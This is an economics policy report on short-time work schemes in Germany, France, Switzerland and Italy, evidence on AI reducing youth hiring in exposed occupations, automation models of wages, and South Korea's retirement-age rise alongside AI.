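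In 2009 and 2020, the government also took over social contributions that employers normally pay for the missing hours. If it refunds all of them, keeping both employees costs the firm €4,840, the same as dismissing one. The firm can then keep both for as long as the subsidy lasts, even if it doubts the work will return.

### Germany's recession of 2009

Germany's experience in 2009 made Kurzarbeit an international model. GDP fell by 5.6% in Germany and 2.8% in France, according to Berson, Camatte and Nevoux. Yet unemployment rose by 0.2 points in Germany, to 7.5%, and by 1.6 points in France, to 9.4%. Trésor-Economics' *Short-time working schemes in France and Germany* (2012) reports that nearly 1.5 million people were on short time in Germany that year, compared with 0.3 million in France. From 2007 to 2010 the schemes cost about €10 billion in Germany and €1 billion in France.

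This comparison probably gives Kurzarbeit too much credit, because German employers had other ways to save money without dismissing people. Berson and colleagues say that collective agreements on working time and wages made a major contribution. The national figures also can't show how many of the 1.5 million would have lost their jobs without Kurzarbeit.

Comparing firms that used short time with firms that did not understates the scheme's benefits, because firms in trouble are the ones that apply. In France, firms on short time had 11% lower employment growth in 2009 than other firms, and more of them had closed by the end of 2010.

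### Where short time saved jobs

Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, addressed this problem by using differences between local offices. In 2008 the share of applications officials approved ranged from 45% to 100% across France's départements. Where approval rates were low, officials also tended to reply slowly and later reverse refusals. Two firms facing the same slump could therefore have very different chances of getting help. To measure the slump without using a firm's own results, they used the sales of other firms in the same industry and area.

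Across all firms, short-time work had no detectable effect on employment. But among the fifth of firms facing the worst slump, each additional worker on the scheme saved 0.6 of a job. Total hours at these firms rose, because the jobs saved added more hours than the scheme cut. These firms also grew faster up to 2011, so the scheme did not just delay dismissals. In the other four fifths, it cut hours without detectably saving jobs.

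In the hardest-hit firms, each job saved cost the state €2,700, or 7% of a year's labour costs. The cost rose to 45% when Cahuc and colleagues included the subsidies paid to all the other firms, which implies that only about a sixth of the money went to firms where it saved jobs. The 45% still compares well with the tax cuts that accompanied the 35-hour week, which cost 63% of a year's gross wage per job saved. One reason may be that French employers paid much of the cost themselves. They owed workers at least €6.84 for each hour not worked, and the state refunded no more than €3.84 under the standard scheme.

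Banque de France (2023) estimates that short-time work saved 30,000 jobs in France in 2009 and 2010. About 300,000 people were on short time in 2009, so that is roughly one job saved for every ten workers, which also suggests that many of the supported jobs would have survived anyway.

In a shorter article on the same research, Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021) suggest paying only when an employee loses many hours, because people whose hours fall slightly are rarely at risk of dismissal. The German rule requires a loss of more than 10% of pay, which is a low threshold.

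Kopp and Siegenthaler found larger benefits in Switzerland. They compared workplaces whose applications were approved in 2009 with workplaces whose applications were rejected, relying on some cantons being stricter for reasons unrelated to the applicants. They estimate that without short time, dismissals at the 7,857 approved workplaces would have made another 20,600 people unemployed by 2012, about 0.47% of the labour force. More than a third of them would have become long-term unemployed. The scheme prevented these dismissals instead of postponing them, and the savings on unemployment benefits may have covered its cost. The estimate is too high if officials also rejected some firms because those firms looked too weak to save. But the French results, which don't depend on comparing approved and rejected applicants, also show that short time can save jobs where demand has fallen sharply.

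### Where it only delayed the losses

Italy's recession lasted much longer. In *Subsidizing labour hoarding in recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2022) used eligibility rules based on firm size and industry to estimate the effects of short-time work. It cut hours and preserved jobs at first, but they found no long-term gain in employment. Firms with low productivity were more likely to join, and many of them did not recover.

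The scheme also affected firms that did not use it. According to VoxEU's *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions*, these firms hired fewer people and grew more slowly where short-time work was more common. Without the subsidy, they might have hired some of the workers it kept at struggling firms. Productivity growth in the local labour market also slowed slightly.

In Germany, Brinkmann and colleagues studied what happens when Kurzarbeit support runs out. Employment at participating firms had been falling by about 0.5% a month. Firms that left the scheme early soon stabilised, while those that used their full entitlement began to shrink faster. Most of the additional workers who left went straight to another employer, and the risk of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points. That risk did not jump even in areas with high unemployment. Firms that used their full entitlement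 were probably in worse trouble to begin with, so we would expect them to shrink faster. But if the subsidy had been preventing a large rise in unemployment, many more people should have become unemployed when it ended.

A sudden change in 2012 allows a better test. On 25 November the labour minister, Ursula von der Leyen, was still rejecting a longer time limit on short-time work. On 7 December she announced that the limit would double from six months to 12. A firm that had started short-time work in July could now continue for an extra six months, while a firm that had started in May had already used up its six months.

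A year after short time began, workers at firms with the longer limit were no more likely to have a job than those at firms with the shorter one. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.3 percentage points, give or take about two points, so a small gain is possible. Workers at firms with the longer limit were 2.8 points more likely to be with the same employer, but that could be due to chance. Pay differed more clearly, growing by up to 5.9 points more over four years at firms with the longer limit. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that firms with less support kept their staff by holding down wages, so the extension worked mainly as a wage subsidy.

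The direction of this result is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. In the example above, six more months of the allowance would be worth €3,780. A 5.9% increase on €4,000 a month would add up to that much in 16 months. The economy also recovered quickly after 2012, so few firms needed the extra time. The study is good evidence that extending support can be wasteful, but it does not contradict the Swiss and French findings, which concern whether a firm gets any support at all.

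### The pandemic

By 13 April 2020, 725,000 German firms had applied for short-time work because of the pandemic, compared with 1,900 in February. At the peak, about one in six employees was on short time. The scheme cost around €22 billion in 2020.

Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026), researchers at the German employment agency's institute, the IAB, judge in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* that Kurzarbeit stabilised employment and prevented a steep rise in unemployment. The pandemic suited the scheme because the fall in demand was temporary, and much of the prolonged use was in services such as hotels and restaurants, which had less need to change than manufacturing. For Switzerland, the think tank Avenir Suisse estimates that short-time work saved about 120,000 jobs and kept unemployment at 3.3% instead of 5.5%.

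Records of individual German workers are less encouraging. Brinkmann and colleagues found that workers on short time in 2020 and 2021 stayed with their employer more often than similar colleagues, and fewer of them had moved to other firms. This suggests that the scheme did more to keep people at the same firm than to keep them out of unemployment. But employers chose which workers to put on short time, which may have skewed the comparison. The comparison also can't show how many firms would have closed without the subsidy.

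It is unclear which workers firms put on short time. The 2025 version of the study says firms chose workers they were otherwise less likely to keep, but the abstract of an earlier version, *Short Time Work Extensions*, says they favoured workers who were likely to stay anyway. If the earlier version is right, there was much more deadweight.

Some firms also cheated. French officials had examined 3,000 applications by the end of June 2020 and suspected fraud in 850. A common trick was to have staff work from home while the state paid for the hours they were supposedly not working.

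### When demand does not come back

If a firm has lost its customers for good, keeping its staff on shorter hours only delays their move to other work. Meanwhile, their skills may go out of date, and growing firms have fewer people to recruit. Cahuc and colleagues cite a model of the German labour market in which short-time work causes large output losses because other firms fill fewer of their vacancies.

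Nobody knows at the start of a slump how long it will last. Fitzenberger and colleagues think Germany's current industrial weakness is mainly structural, because energy is expensive and Chinese competitors have caught up. They opposed keeping the 24-month limit on Kurzarbeit for 2026. Between 2009 and 2018, only about 6% of participating firms used the full time allowed, and these were the ones that kept shrinking afterwards.

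The employers' federation, BDA (2025), whose members receive the support, also said that short-time work was unsuitable for structural problems. The trade union federation, DGB, supported the longer limit because it lets firms plan ahead and keeps know-how in the company. These are good reasons to keep a toolmaker if orders will return, but not if the product has lost its market.

One remedy is to make long use more expensive for firms. Fitzenberger and colleagues recommend "experience rating", under which firms that rely heavily on short time repay some of the money or pay higher contributions in better years. This gives firms with no future less reason to join, while those that expect to recover can still afford it. Work-sharing insurance, the American version of short time, already includes such a charge, because the payments can raise the employer's later insurance taxes. A worker whose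 hours fall by 20% draws 20% of the weekly unemployment benefit. Few American employers use the scheme. Cahuc and colleagues cite a study by Tracey and Polachek, which found that work-sharing reduced layoffs at firms sensitive to the business cycle but not at others.

### People who have not been hired yet

Short-time work protects people who already have jobs. In Germany, someone who joins a firm after its work has fallen off can receive the short-time allowance only if there were compelling reasons for the hire or if the recruit has just finished an apprenticeship. Workers whose existing fixed-term contracts are renewed also keep their right to the allowance. People in mini-jobs, a form of low-paid work common among students, are not eligible. The exception for apprentices helps many young Germans, but a graduate applying from outside gets nothing from the scheme.

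A firm with idle staff has little reason to recruit, but it would probably hire few people in a slump anyway. At the German firms that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, monthly hiring stayed at about 1% of staff when Kurzarbeit support ended, which gives no sign that the scheme had been keeping newcomers out.

Short time could help or hurt newcomers looking for work at other firms. It keeps some experienced workers from becoming unemployed and applying for the same vacancies, though the Austrian evidence suggests that this matters more to people close to them in age than to school-leavers. In Italy, firms outside the scheme hired less, so jobless people did not fill all the openings that the retained workers left. In Switzerland, young adults suffered more than most during the pandemic, even though up to a quarter of the workforce was on short time.

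### Training and moving to another job

Governments have tried to make short time more useful in a structural crisis by linking it to training, since employees have free hours and the state already replaces part of their pay. Yet in the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5% of German short-time workers and 10% of participating firms used the time for training. From 2022 to mid-2024, the state refunded some social contributions if employees trained, but few firms took up the offer. A firm that expects orders to return next month can't easily commit people to a long course, and a firm that expects to lose its workers has little reason to train them for another employer.

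Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest requiring training when support lasts longer than about six months. France and Spain did more than Germany to combine training with support during the pandemic, and Spain also encouraged workers to move to other firms. There is no reliable evidence yet on whether these measures worked.

Germany has a separate transfer allowance for people whose jobs are disappearing permanently because their firm is restructuring. They usually leave their employer for a transfer company, which employs them for up to a year while they train and look for work. The allowance replaces the same share of lost net pay as ordinary Kurzarbeit.

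Since April 2024, Germany has also offered a qualification allowance for workers whose jobs are at risk from structural change but who could do different work for the same employer. It replaces 60 or 67% of the net pay they lose while training, and the employer pays for the course. The firm doesn't have to show that it has too little work, so it can retrain people before their old tasks disappear, but it has to know which new tasks it will need them for.

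## Whom AI is displacing, and whether work could become scarce

Short-time work and retraining allowances are for people who already have a job, but so far AI seems to have done the most harm to young people trying to get one.

The most detailed evidence is American. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI systems can do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81),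 up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

Employment in the whole age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and employment at all ages rose by 6%. So the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners, not because young people in exposed jobs left or lost them more often than before.

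French employers have done much the same. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a Banque de France post, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, but that fewer contracts are ending too. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year, but this figure counts hires. The number of jobs lost must be smaller, since people are also leaving their jobs less often.

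### Is it AI or a general hiring slowdown?

Beginners do badly whenever firms stop hiring, and American interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing people of the same age in different occupations removes the effect of a slowdown that hits every occupation equally, but not of one that hits office work hardest, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for other differences between occupations. The table shows employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

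| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −0.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −0.9 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −2.7 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −2.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −2.9 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains little of it, but adjusting for education halves it. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. It is unclear whether to adjust for education. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic, the lower figures are right. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

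The timing is also in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed American occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employment fell later because people left and employers, having frozen hiring, did not replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that part of the fall is unrelated to AI. Exposed jobs for young people boomed in the pandemic and have lost 30 points relative to other jobs since mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 came after November 2022. The 2022 freeze is a poor explanation for a gap that was still widening four years later, though it explains the start of the decline well.

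A more serious weakness is that the gap looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and 2 points is within that survey's margin of error. ADP's sample has too many large firms and leaves out firms that closed. The 19% is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

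Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, attribute most of the fall in hiring of beginners to remote work. Its effect is hard to separate from that of AI, because the jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can do. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports the same overlap in France.

European and Canadian researchers have been more sceptical. In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, a European Central Bank study, Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva (2026) asked whether employment among 15- to 24-year-olds in the euro area was weaker than economic growth would predict. They estimated how youth employment had moved with growth since 2008, then calculated the change that growth did not explain. If growth would normally bring 0.5% more young workers but their number falls by 1%, the unexplained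 change is −1.5 percentage points. For young people overall, the unexplained change has been only slightly negative since late 2024, after two years of unusually strong hiring.

Information and communication technology was the exception. Youth employment there fell by 18.6% between early 2023 and early 2026, more than the sector's slowdown explains. Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva say the evidence is not yet enough to blame AI. Their method can't isolate AI's effect, because the unexplained part of the fall also includes any correction for overhiring during the pandemic.

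The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) finds that in every country it analysed, unemployment among young graduates had been rising relative to the rest of the working-age population since before the pandemic. The OECD therefore thinks language models have played a limited role so far. This timing is good evidence that AI did not start the trend, but it doesn't rule out that AI has made it worse.

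A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but reports hints that some people are struggling to find work in the most exposed occupations. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is behind the weak US job market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees.

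The American comparison assumes that AI's effects stay within exposed occupations, but AI could also make it harder to find work in occupations it barely touches. A graduate who can't find office work may take a job in a shop, as Mohnen found when fewer older Americans retired, and that leaves one less job for people without degrees. On balance, AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners in the most exposed jobs, though by less than the American headline figure suggests, and a weak labour market accounts for much of the rest.

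### When AI does the beginner's work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations where AI mostly does tasks itself from those where it mostly helps people do them. Where automation was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations), employment growth was 9.8 points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds and only 0.6 points lower for people over 50. Where AI gave more help, growth was 2.4 points higher for people in their forties and 1.5 points higher for those over 50.

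Their tentative explanation is that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a beginner has to offer. It is much worse at replacing what people learn from years of practice, and it may make that experience more valuable. An experienced lawyer, for example, can tell which AI-drafted clauses would cause trouble in court.

There is some evidence against this explanation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced customer-service agents most, by passing on what the best agents did. But firms may not hire more beginners just because a tool makes them more productive. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, cites customer service as an example of an occupation where employment of older workers, unlike that of young ones, has held steady or grown since ChatGPT's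 release.

If AI does replace beginners and help experienced staff, an older worker's exit is less likely to lead to a job for a young person. When a supervisor retires and colleagues move up, the job left for an outsider is near the bottom, and that is now the job the firm is most likely to give to software. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 exits, a refill rate of 80% and a 25% share for the young produced 200 youth jobs, or a net 50 after losses from taxes and wages. If AI takes half of the posts that employers would have refilled, the result is

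1,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 − 150 = −50

Even this may be too favourable, because AI could also take some of the jobs further down the chain, which would lower the 25% too.

A retirement also removes someone who could have trained a beginner. Suppose each experienced engineer can supervise two trainees. A firm with ten engineers has room for 20 trainees, and if one engineer retires it has room for 18. Firms already had little reason to train people, since trainees can leave for a competitor as soon as they finish. They have even less reason if AI can do the simple work that used to cover the cost of employing a trainee. Every firm may then hope to hire experienced staff trained elsewhere, and in ten years there may not be enough of them.

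AI might lead older workers to leave on their own, making it unnecessary to pay them to go. Ann Bartel and Nachum Sicherman found in *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (1993) that unexpected bursts of technical change led Americans to retire sooner, because learning new methods is hardly worthwhile for someone with two years left to work. There is no clear sign that AI is having this effect. In the ADP data, employment growth for people over 50 was only 0.9 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, with a margin of error of about 6 points. One of the Claude comparisons showed slower growth for this age group in occupations that use AI heavily, but the estimate from newer data was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

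So employers in exposed occupations seem to want to keep their experienced staff. An early-exit scheme would be paying those people to leave.

### Is it still a fallacy?

Economists usually answer fears about automation by saying that it increases the demand for work. If AI lets a firm produce more cheaply, the firm can cut its prices and sell more, or its owners and staff can spend the extra income elsewhere. New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940.

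Early data on AI gives some support for this. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that employment and sales rose at French firms after they adopted AI, although employment fell where firms used it for administrative processes. The gains may overstate AI's effect on the whole country, because firms that grow can take customers from firms that don't. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect on employment. It adds that some employers blame AI for redundancies they wanted to make for other reasons.

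In the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen takes the standard reply to its extreme. He calls the fear of job losses an instance of the lump-of-labour fallacy. He argues that even if machines took over all existing work, prices would collapse, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could to meet it. He gives no evidence that the entrepreneurs would need people as well as AI.

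The best argument on the other side is based on that gap. In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind argued that the reply contains a fallacy of its own. The amount of work isn't fixed, and technology increases it, but that doesn't mean people will be the best choice for doing the additional work. Past machines could do only a few things, so employers had to give most new tasks to people. An AI system that can learn new tasks as quickly as a person, at lower cost, could do them from the start.

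Women's entry into work and the growth of labour forces over the past century show that an economy can create jobs for many more people. This evidence doesn't settle whether work could become scarce when employers can use AI instead of hiring people.

### How the cost of AI limits pay

The number of human jobs then depends largely on price. Suppose AI can do an hour of a junior analyst's work for €9, including licence, electricity and the time someone spends checking it. No employer will pay a person more than €9 for that hour, or €10.80 if the person gets 20% more done. If the minimum wage and social contributions bring the cost of an hour of human work to €15, employers will not hire anyone for this work, however much of it there is.

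When 1,000 people who do such work retire, employers would normally compete for the remaining workers, raise their pay and recruit newcomers. In this example, they instead switch to AI as soon as a person costs more than €9, so machines do the retirees' work and no jobs open. Nobody has observed this in a real labour market. It follows from assuming that AI is a close substitute, available in any quantity at a constant cost.

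The last part of that assumption may not hold. If computing power is scarce and an hour of it earns €500 in drug design, nobody will use it for bookkeeping, and bookkeepers will keep their jobs even if AI is better at the work. Their pay is limited by the rental price of AI, which can be far above the cost of running it. This protects workers only while computing power stays scarce, and high rents are a strong reason to build more. Some people will also always prefer a human nurse or teacher, and the rental price of AI doesn't limit pay in jobs where customers are paying partly for a human.

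Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh put these ideas into a model of the whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do.) Production requires many tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do the simpler ones, people can do all of them, and progress raises the share that machines can do. In a simple version, let *f* be that share, K the number of machines and H the number of people, and let each produce one unit of any task it can do. If tasks are hard to replace with one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), then output Q and the wage w are given by

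1/Q = f²/K + (1 − f)²/H and w = [(1 − f)Q/H]²

This holds until *f* reaches K ÷ (K + H). Beyond that point, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they can do, so people and machines work on the same tasks and earn the same. Output is then K + H and the wage is 1. The table uses invented numbers and assumes 100 people.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 300 machines | Output | Wage with 600 machines | Output |
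|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 171 | 1.71 | 175 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 300 | 2.94 | 343 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 400 | 2.56 | 640 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 400 | 1.00 | 700 |

At first automation raises pay, because machines supply plenty of the simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable. The standard reply fits these rows. Pay falls when automation gets ahead of investment. When machines can do three quarters of tasks, pay has dropped to 1 with 300 machines but is still 2.56 with 600. In the bottom row, doubling the number of machines raises output from 400 to 700 but doesn't change pay.

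Korinek and Suh show that long-run wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. If there are always enough tasks that are too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Scarce resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land, could make the fall worse.

The model can also show what happens when older people leave. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people retire and there are 300 machines.

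| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage of those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Falls from 300 to 277 | Rises from 2.25 to 2.37 |
| 90% | Falls from 400 to 390 | Stays at 1.00 |

The other workers gain a little from the retirements when machines can do half of the tasks, because human work is then scarce, but they gain nothing when machines can do 90%. This calculation is an inference from Korinek and Suh's model, which they did not build to study retirement. The model assumes that everyone finds work at the going wage. In practice, minimum wages and benefits would keep some people's wages above the cost of AI, and those people would be unemployed. Retirements would not help them either, because AI would still be cheaper.

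So people who fear for their jobs could be right that paid work will become scarce but wrong that sending some workers home would leave more work for the others.

### Slow change, a passing shock or near-complete automation

How well the old argument holds up depends on how fast AI takes over work and whether people can still do some of it better or more cheaply than AI.

| | What limits the number of human jobs | What an older worker's exit does |
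|---|---|---|
| Slow change | How many people are able and willing to work | Reduces total employment in the long run |
| Fast but passing shock | How quickly new work for people appears | May open a job for a few years, if the employer refills the post with a person |
| Near-complete automation | What AI costs compared with people | Opens no job where AI is a close substitute |

The belief that there is a fixed amount of work is as mistaken as ever if AI displaces workers slowly, but it can be roughly true for a while if AI displaces them faster than new work can absorb them. Suppose AI eliminates 4% of jobs a year for two years, and new work can absorb 1% of the workforce a year. After two years, 6% of the workforce is out of work because of AI, and finding jobs for them all takes another six years. Someone who leaves school at 18 when the losses begin would be 26 before the labour market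 is back to normal. The central bank can help by encouraging spending, but it can't train people for new work or speed up the founding of firms that need them.

Current evidence fits slow change for the workforce as a whole. In the ADP data, employment is still growing even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, where it rose by 4% for all ages combined. Beginners in those occupations may already be in the second case, although their basic pay has hardly moved relative to that of other young people. Falling pay would have suggested that AI's cost had begun to limit wages, but steady pay is only weak evidence against this, because employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to offer new recruits less than they offered the last ones.

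Nobody knows when near-complete automation will arrive, if it does. Korinek and Suh worked through scenarios in which it takes five years and 20 years. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. It gave even odds of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so both dates now look late. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, had AI surpassing the best people at all mental work by the end of 2027. Even then, plumbers and nurses would keep their jobs until robots caught up, but many displaced office workers would compete for those jobs.

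## South Korea: later retirement and AI at the same time

South Korea has raised its retirement age once and is preparing to raise it again, while young people are losing jobs mostly in industries exposed to AI. Later retirement and AI should both mean fewer beginners and more staff in their fifties, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

The Korean retirement age is the age at which an employer may make someone leave because of their age alone, as Human Rights Watch explains. It is separate from the pension age. Many firms used to set it at 55. A law passed in 2013 raised the minimum to 60, starting with large employers in 2016.

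The change was expensive because many Korean firms use seniority pay, which rises with each year of service regardless of performance. The International Monetary Fund's *Republic of Korea Selected Issues* (Lagerborg and Selim, 2025) explains that severance pay also grows with service, so employers often press people to leave early, many of them before 55. One theory is that firms encourage loyalty by paying workers less than they produce when young and more when old. That works only if the high pay stops at a known date. In firms where the retirement age had been 55, the new rule moved that date to 60 without changing the pay scale.

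The rule mattered mainly in large companies and the public sector. According to the National Assembly Futures Institute, fewer than a fifth of Korean employees stay in their jobs until the retirement age.

### Why the 2016 estimates differ

*The effects of delayed mandatory retirement on elderly and youth employment* (Han, 2020), a study from the state-funded Korea Development Institute (KDI), compared workplaces with more and fewer people whom the new rule allowed to stay. It found that each additional person allowed to stay led to 0.6 more workers aged 55 to 60 and 0.2 fewer aged 15 to 29. Because only about three in five of those allowed to stay did, the loss for each older worker kept was about a third of a youth job (0.2 ÷ 0.6), almost the same as in the Italian provinces. Korean newspapers often quote the 0.2 as the loss for each older worker who stayed, but it is the loss for each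 one allowed to stay.

Young people lost jobs mainly at workplaces with at least 100 staff, or where the retirement age had been 55 or lower. Smaller workplaces showed no loss. Public institutions hired more young people, about 1.2 for each older worker allowed to stay on (Lee, KDI, "One More Extension of Retirement Age Reduces Youth Employment by 0.2"). The law required these institutions, but not private firms, to recruit young people, and they paid for it by cutting older employees' wages in the years before retirement. This worked much like a replacement condition.

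In April 2025, the Bank of Korea and the economist Kim Dae-il of Seoul National University published a much higher estimate. They estimated that each additional worker aged 55 to 59 reduced the number of workers aged 23 to 27 by 0.4 to 1.5. The business daily Asia Economy gives the underlying figures for 2016 to 2024.

| | Older workers gained | Young workers lost | Young lost per older gained |
|---|---|---|---|
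| Regular jobs | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.4 |
| All paid jobs | 80,000 | 110,000 | About 1.4 |

The range therefore seems to describe two kinds of job, not a margin of error. The Bank's 0.4 for regular jobs, those with contracts of a year or more, is close to the KDI figure per worker kept. The dispute is mostly about the other 70,000 youth jobs, which were temporary or casual. Rounding probably accounts for the gap between 1.4 and 1.5.

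The gap probably has more to do with the length of the period studied. The different age groups don't explain it, since the KDI study covers a wider range of young people and should have found more losses. The KDI study appeared in 2020, while the Bank's figures run to 2024. Over those years the gain for older workers shrank, which the Bank attributes to firms encouraging early departures. If the loss among the young stayed the same, the loss per older worker would rise even though the rule was doing no further harm. A longer period also includes more unrelated changes, such as the pandemic and, in the last two years, generative AI.

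### More than one job for one

A ratio of 1.5 is possible if the wage bill is fixed and older workers cost more than the recruits they displace, but not if the number of jobs is fixed.

A study for the Korea Economic Research Institute, a business think tank, estimated what firms would pay if the retirement age were 65. As Asia Economy reports, keeping about 590,000 people aged 60 to 64 would cost 30.2 trillion won a year, or 51.2 million won each. The average worker aged 25 to 29 earns about 33.5 million. If a firm can't spend more on staff and saves the whole amount by not hiring young people, then

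recruits lost per older worker kept = 51.2 ÷ 33.5 = 1.53

This is how employers can claim that the money would pay for 902,000 young workers. But the cost of the older workers includes social insurance and other overheads, while the figure for the young covers only wages. If overheads add 20% to a young worker's wage, the ratio falls to 1.27.

Even that is a maximum, because an older worker's output helps to pay their wage and firms can save money in other ways. The Bank found that between 2013 and 2019 pay fell most among middle-aged workers, so the young did not bear the whole cost. A ratio above one is possible in a firm that is short of cash, but is a poor forecast for firms in general.

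### Youth jobs in industries exposed to AI

The Bank's other line of research includes *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment* (Han and Oh, 2025), which uses national pension enrollment records to track jobs from July 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, to July 2025. Over those three years, the number of jobs held by 15- to 29-year-olds fell by 211,000, with 208,000 of those losses in the half of industries most exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, 146,000 of them in the same industries.

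An August 2026 update extended the period to June 2026. The fall had grown to 285,000 jobs, 268,000 of them (94%) in exposed industries. Workers in their fifties had gained 230,000 jobs. In the update, young people made up 29.3% of new hires in 2024–2026, compared with 36.9% in 2014–2019 (Asia Economy, *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment*, 2026). Unlike in the American payroll data, more young people were also losing jobs they already had. In exposed industries, that number was 49,000 in the past four years, up from 37,000 in 2016–2019.

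IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that young people's employment fell most in a few industries: by 31.4% in information technology services, 27.4% in publishing (which includes software) and 16.6% in computer programming. The 2025 study found no fall in hospitals and schools, which also count as highly exposed to AI. Han and Oh think AI is more likely to help workers there than to replace them.

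### What the 94% does not measure

It is tempting to read the 94% as the share of losses that AI caused. It only shows where the losses were.

It is also a share of a net change, which can look extreme when gains cancel losses. Suppose exposed industries lose 100,000 youth jobs, factories lose 50,000 and hotels gain 45,000. Exposed industries then account for 95% of the net fall, although a third of the lost jobs were in factories. The "exposed" group also covers half of all industries, so it would account for a large part of any fall anyway. If both studies sorted industries in the same way, the share for the latest year alone was lower, at 60,000 of 74,000 jobs, or 81%.

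Much of the fall in the number of young Koreans with regular jobs comes from there being fewer young Koreans. Between May 2022 and May 2026, the population aged 15 to 29 shrank by 9.0%, and the number of them in regular jobs fell by 17.0%, or 434,000, according to The Herald Business. If regular jobs had fallen only in line with population, the loss would have been about 230,000. Population decline therefore doesn't account for the remaining loss of roughly 200,000. The fall also looks larger because it is measured from 2022, a peak year for such jobs.

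The young share of new hires has a similar weakness, because it can fall when firms hire more older people, even if they hire as many young people as before. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's employment dilemma* that people over 60 accounted for nearly three quarters of the annual growth in workers with employment insurance in August 2026.

Korean firms had also been turning away from beginners for other reasons. In February 2025 the Bank attributed 40% of the gap in regular employment between people in their twenties and those in their thirties to firms' preference for experienced recruits, according to Asia Economy's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*. The Bank says AI has sped up a change already under way, and that it doesn't know whether the fall in youth employment will last.

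Studies of occupations give a more mixed picture than studies of industries. From November 2022 to mid-2025, young people's jobs fell in bookkeeping, customer service and writing but rose in computing, finance and personnel management, according to a National Assembly Budget Office analysis reported in Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026). Computing jobs can grow while the programming industry shrinks if banks and manufacturers hire their own developers.

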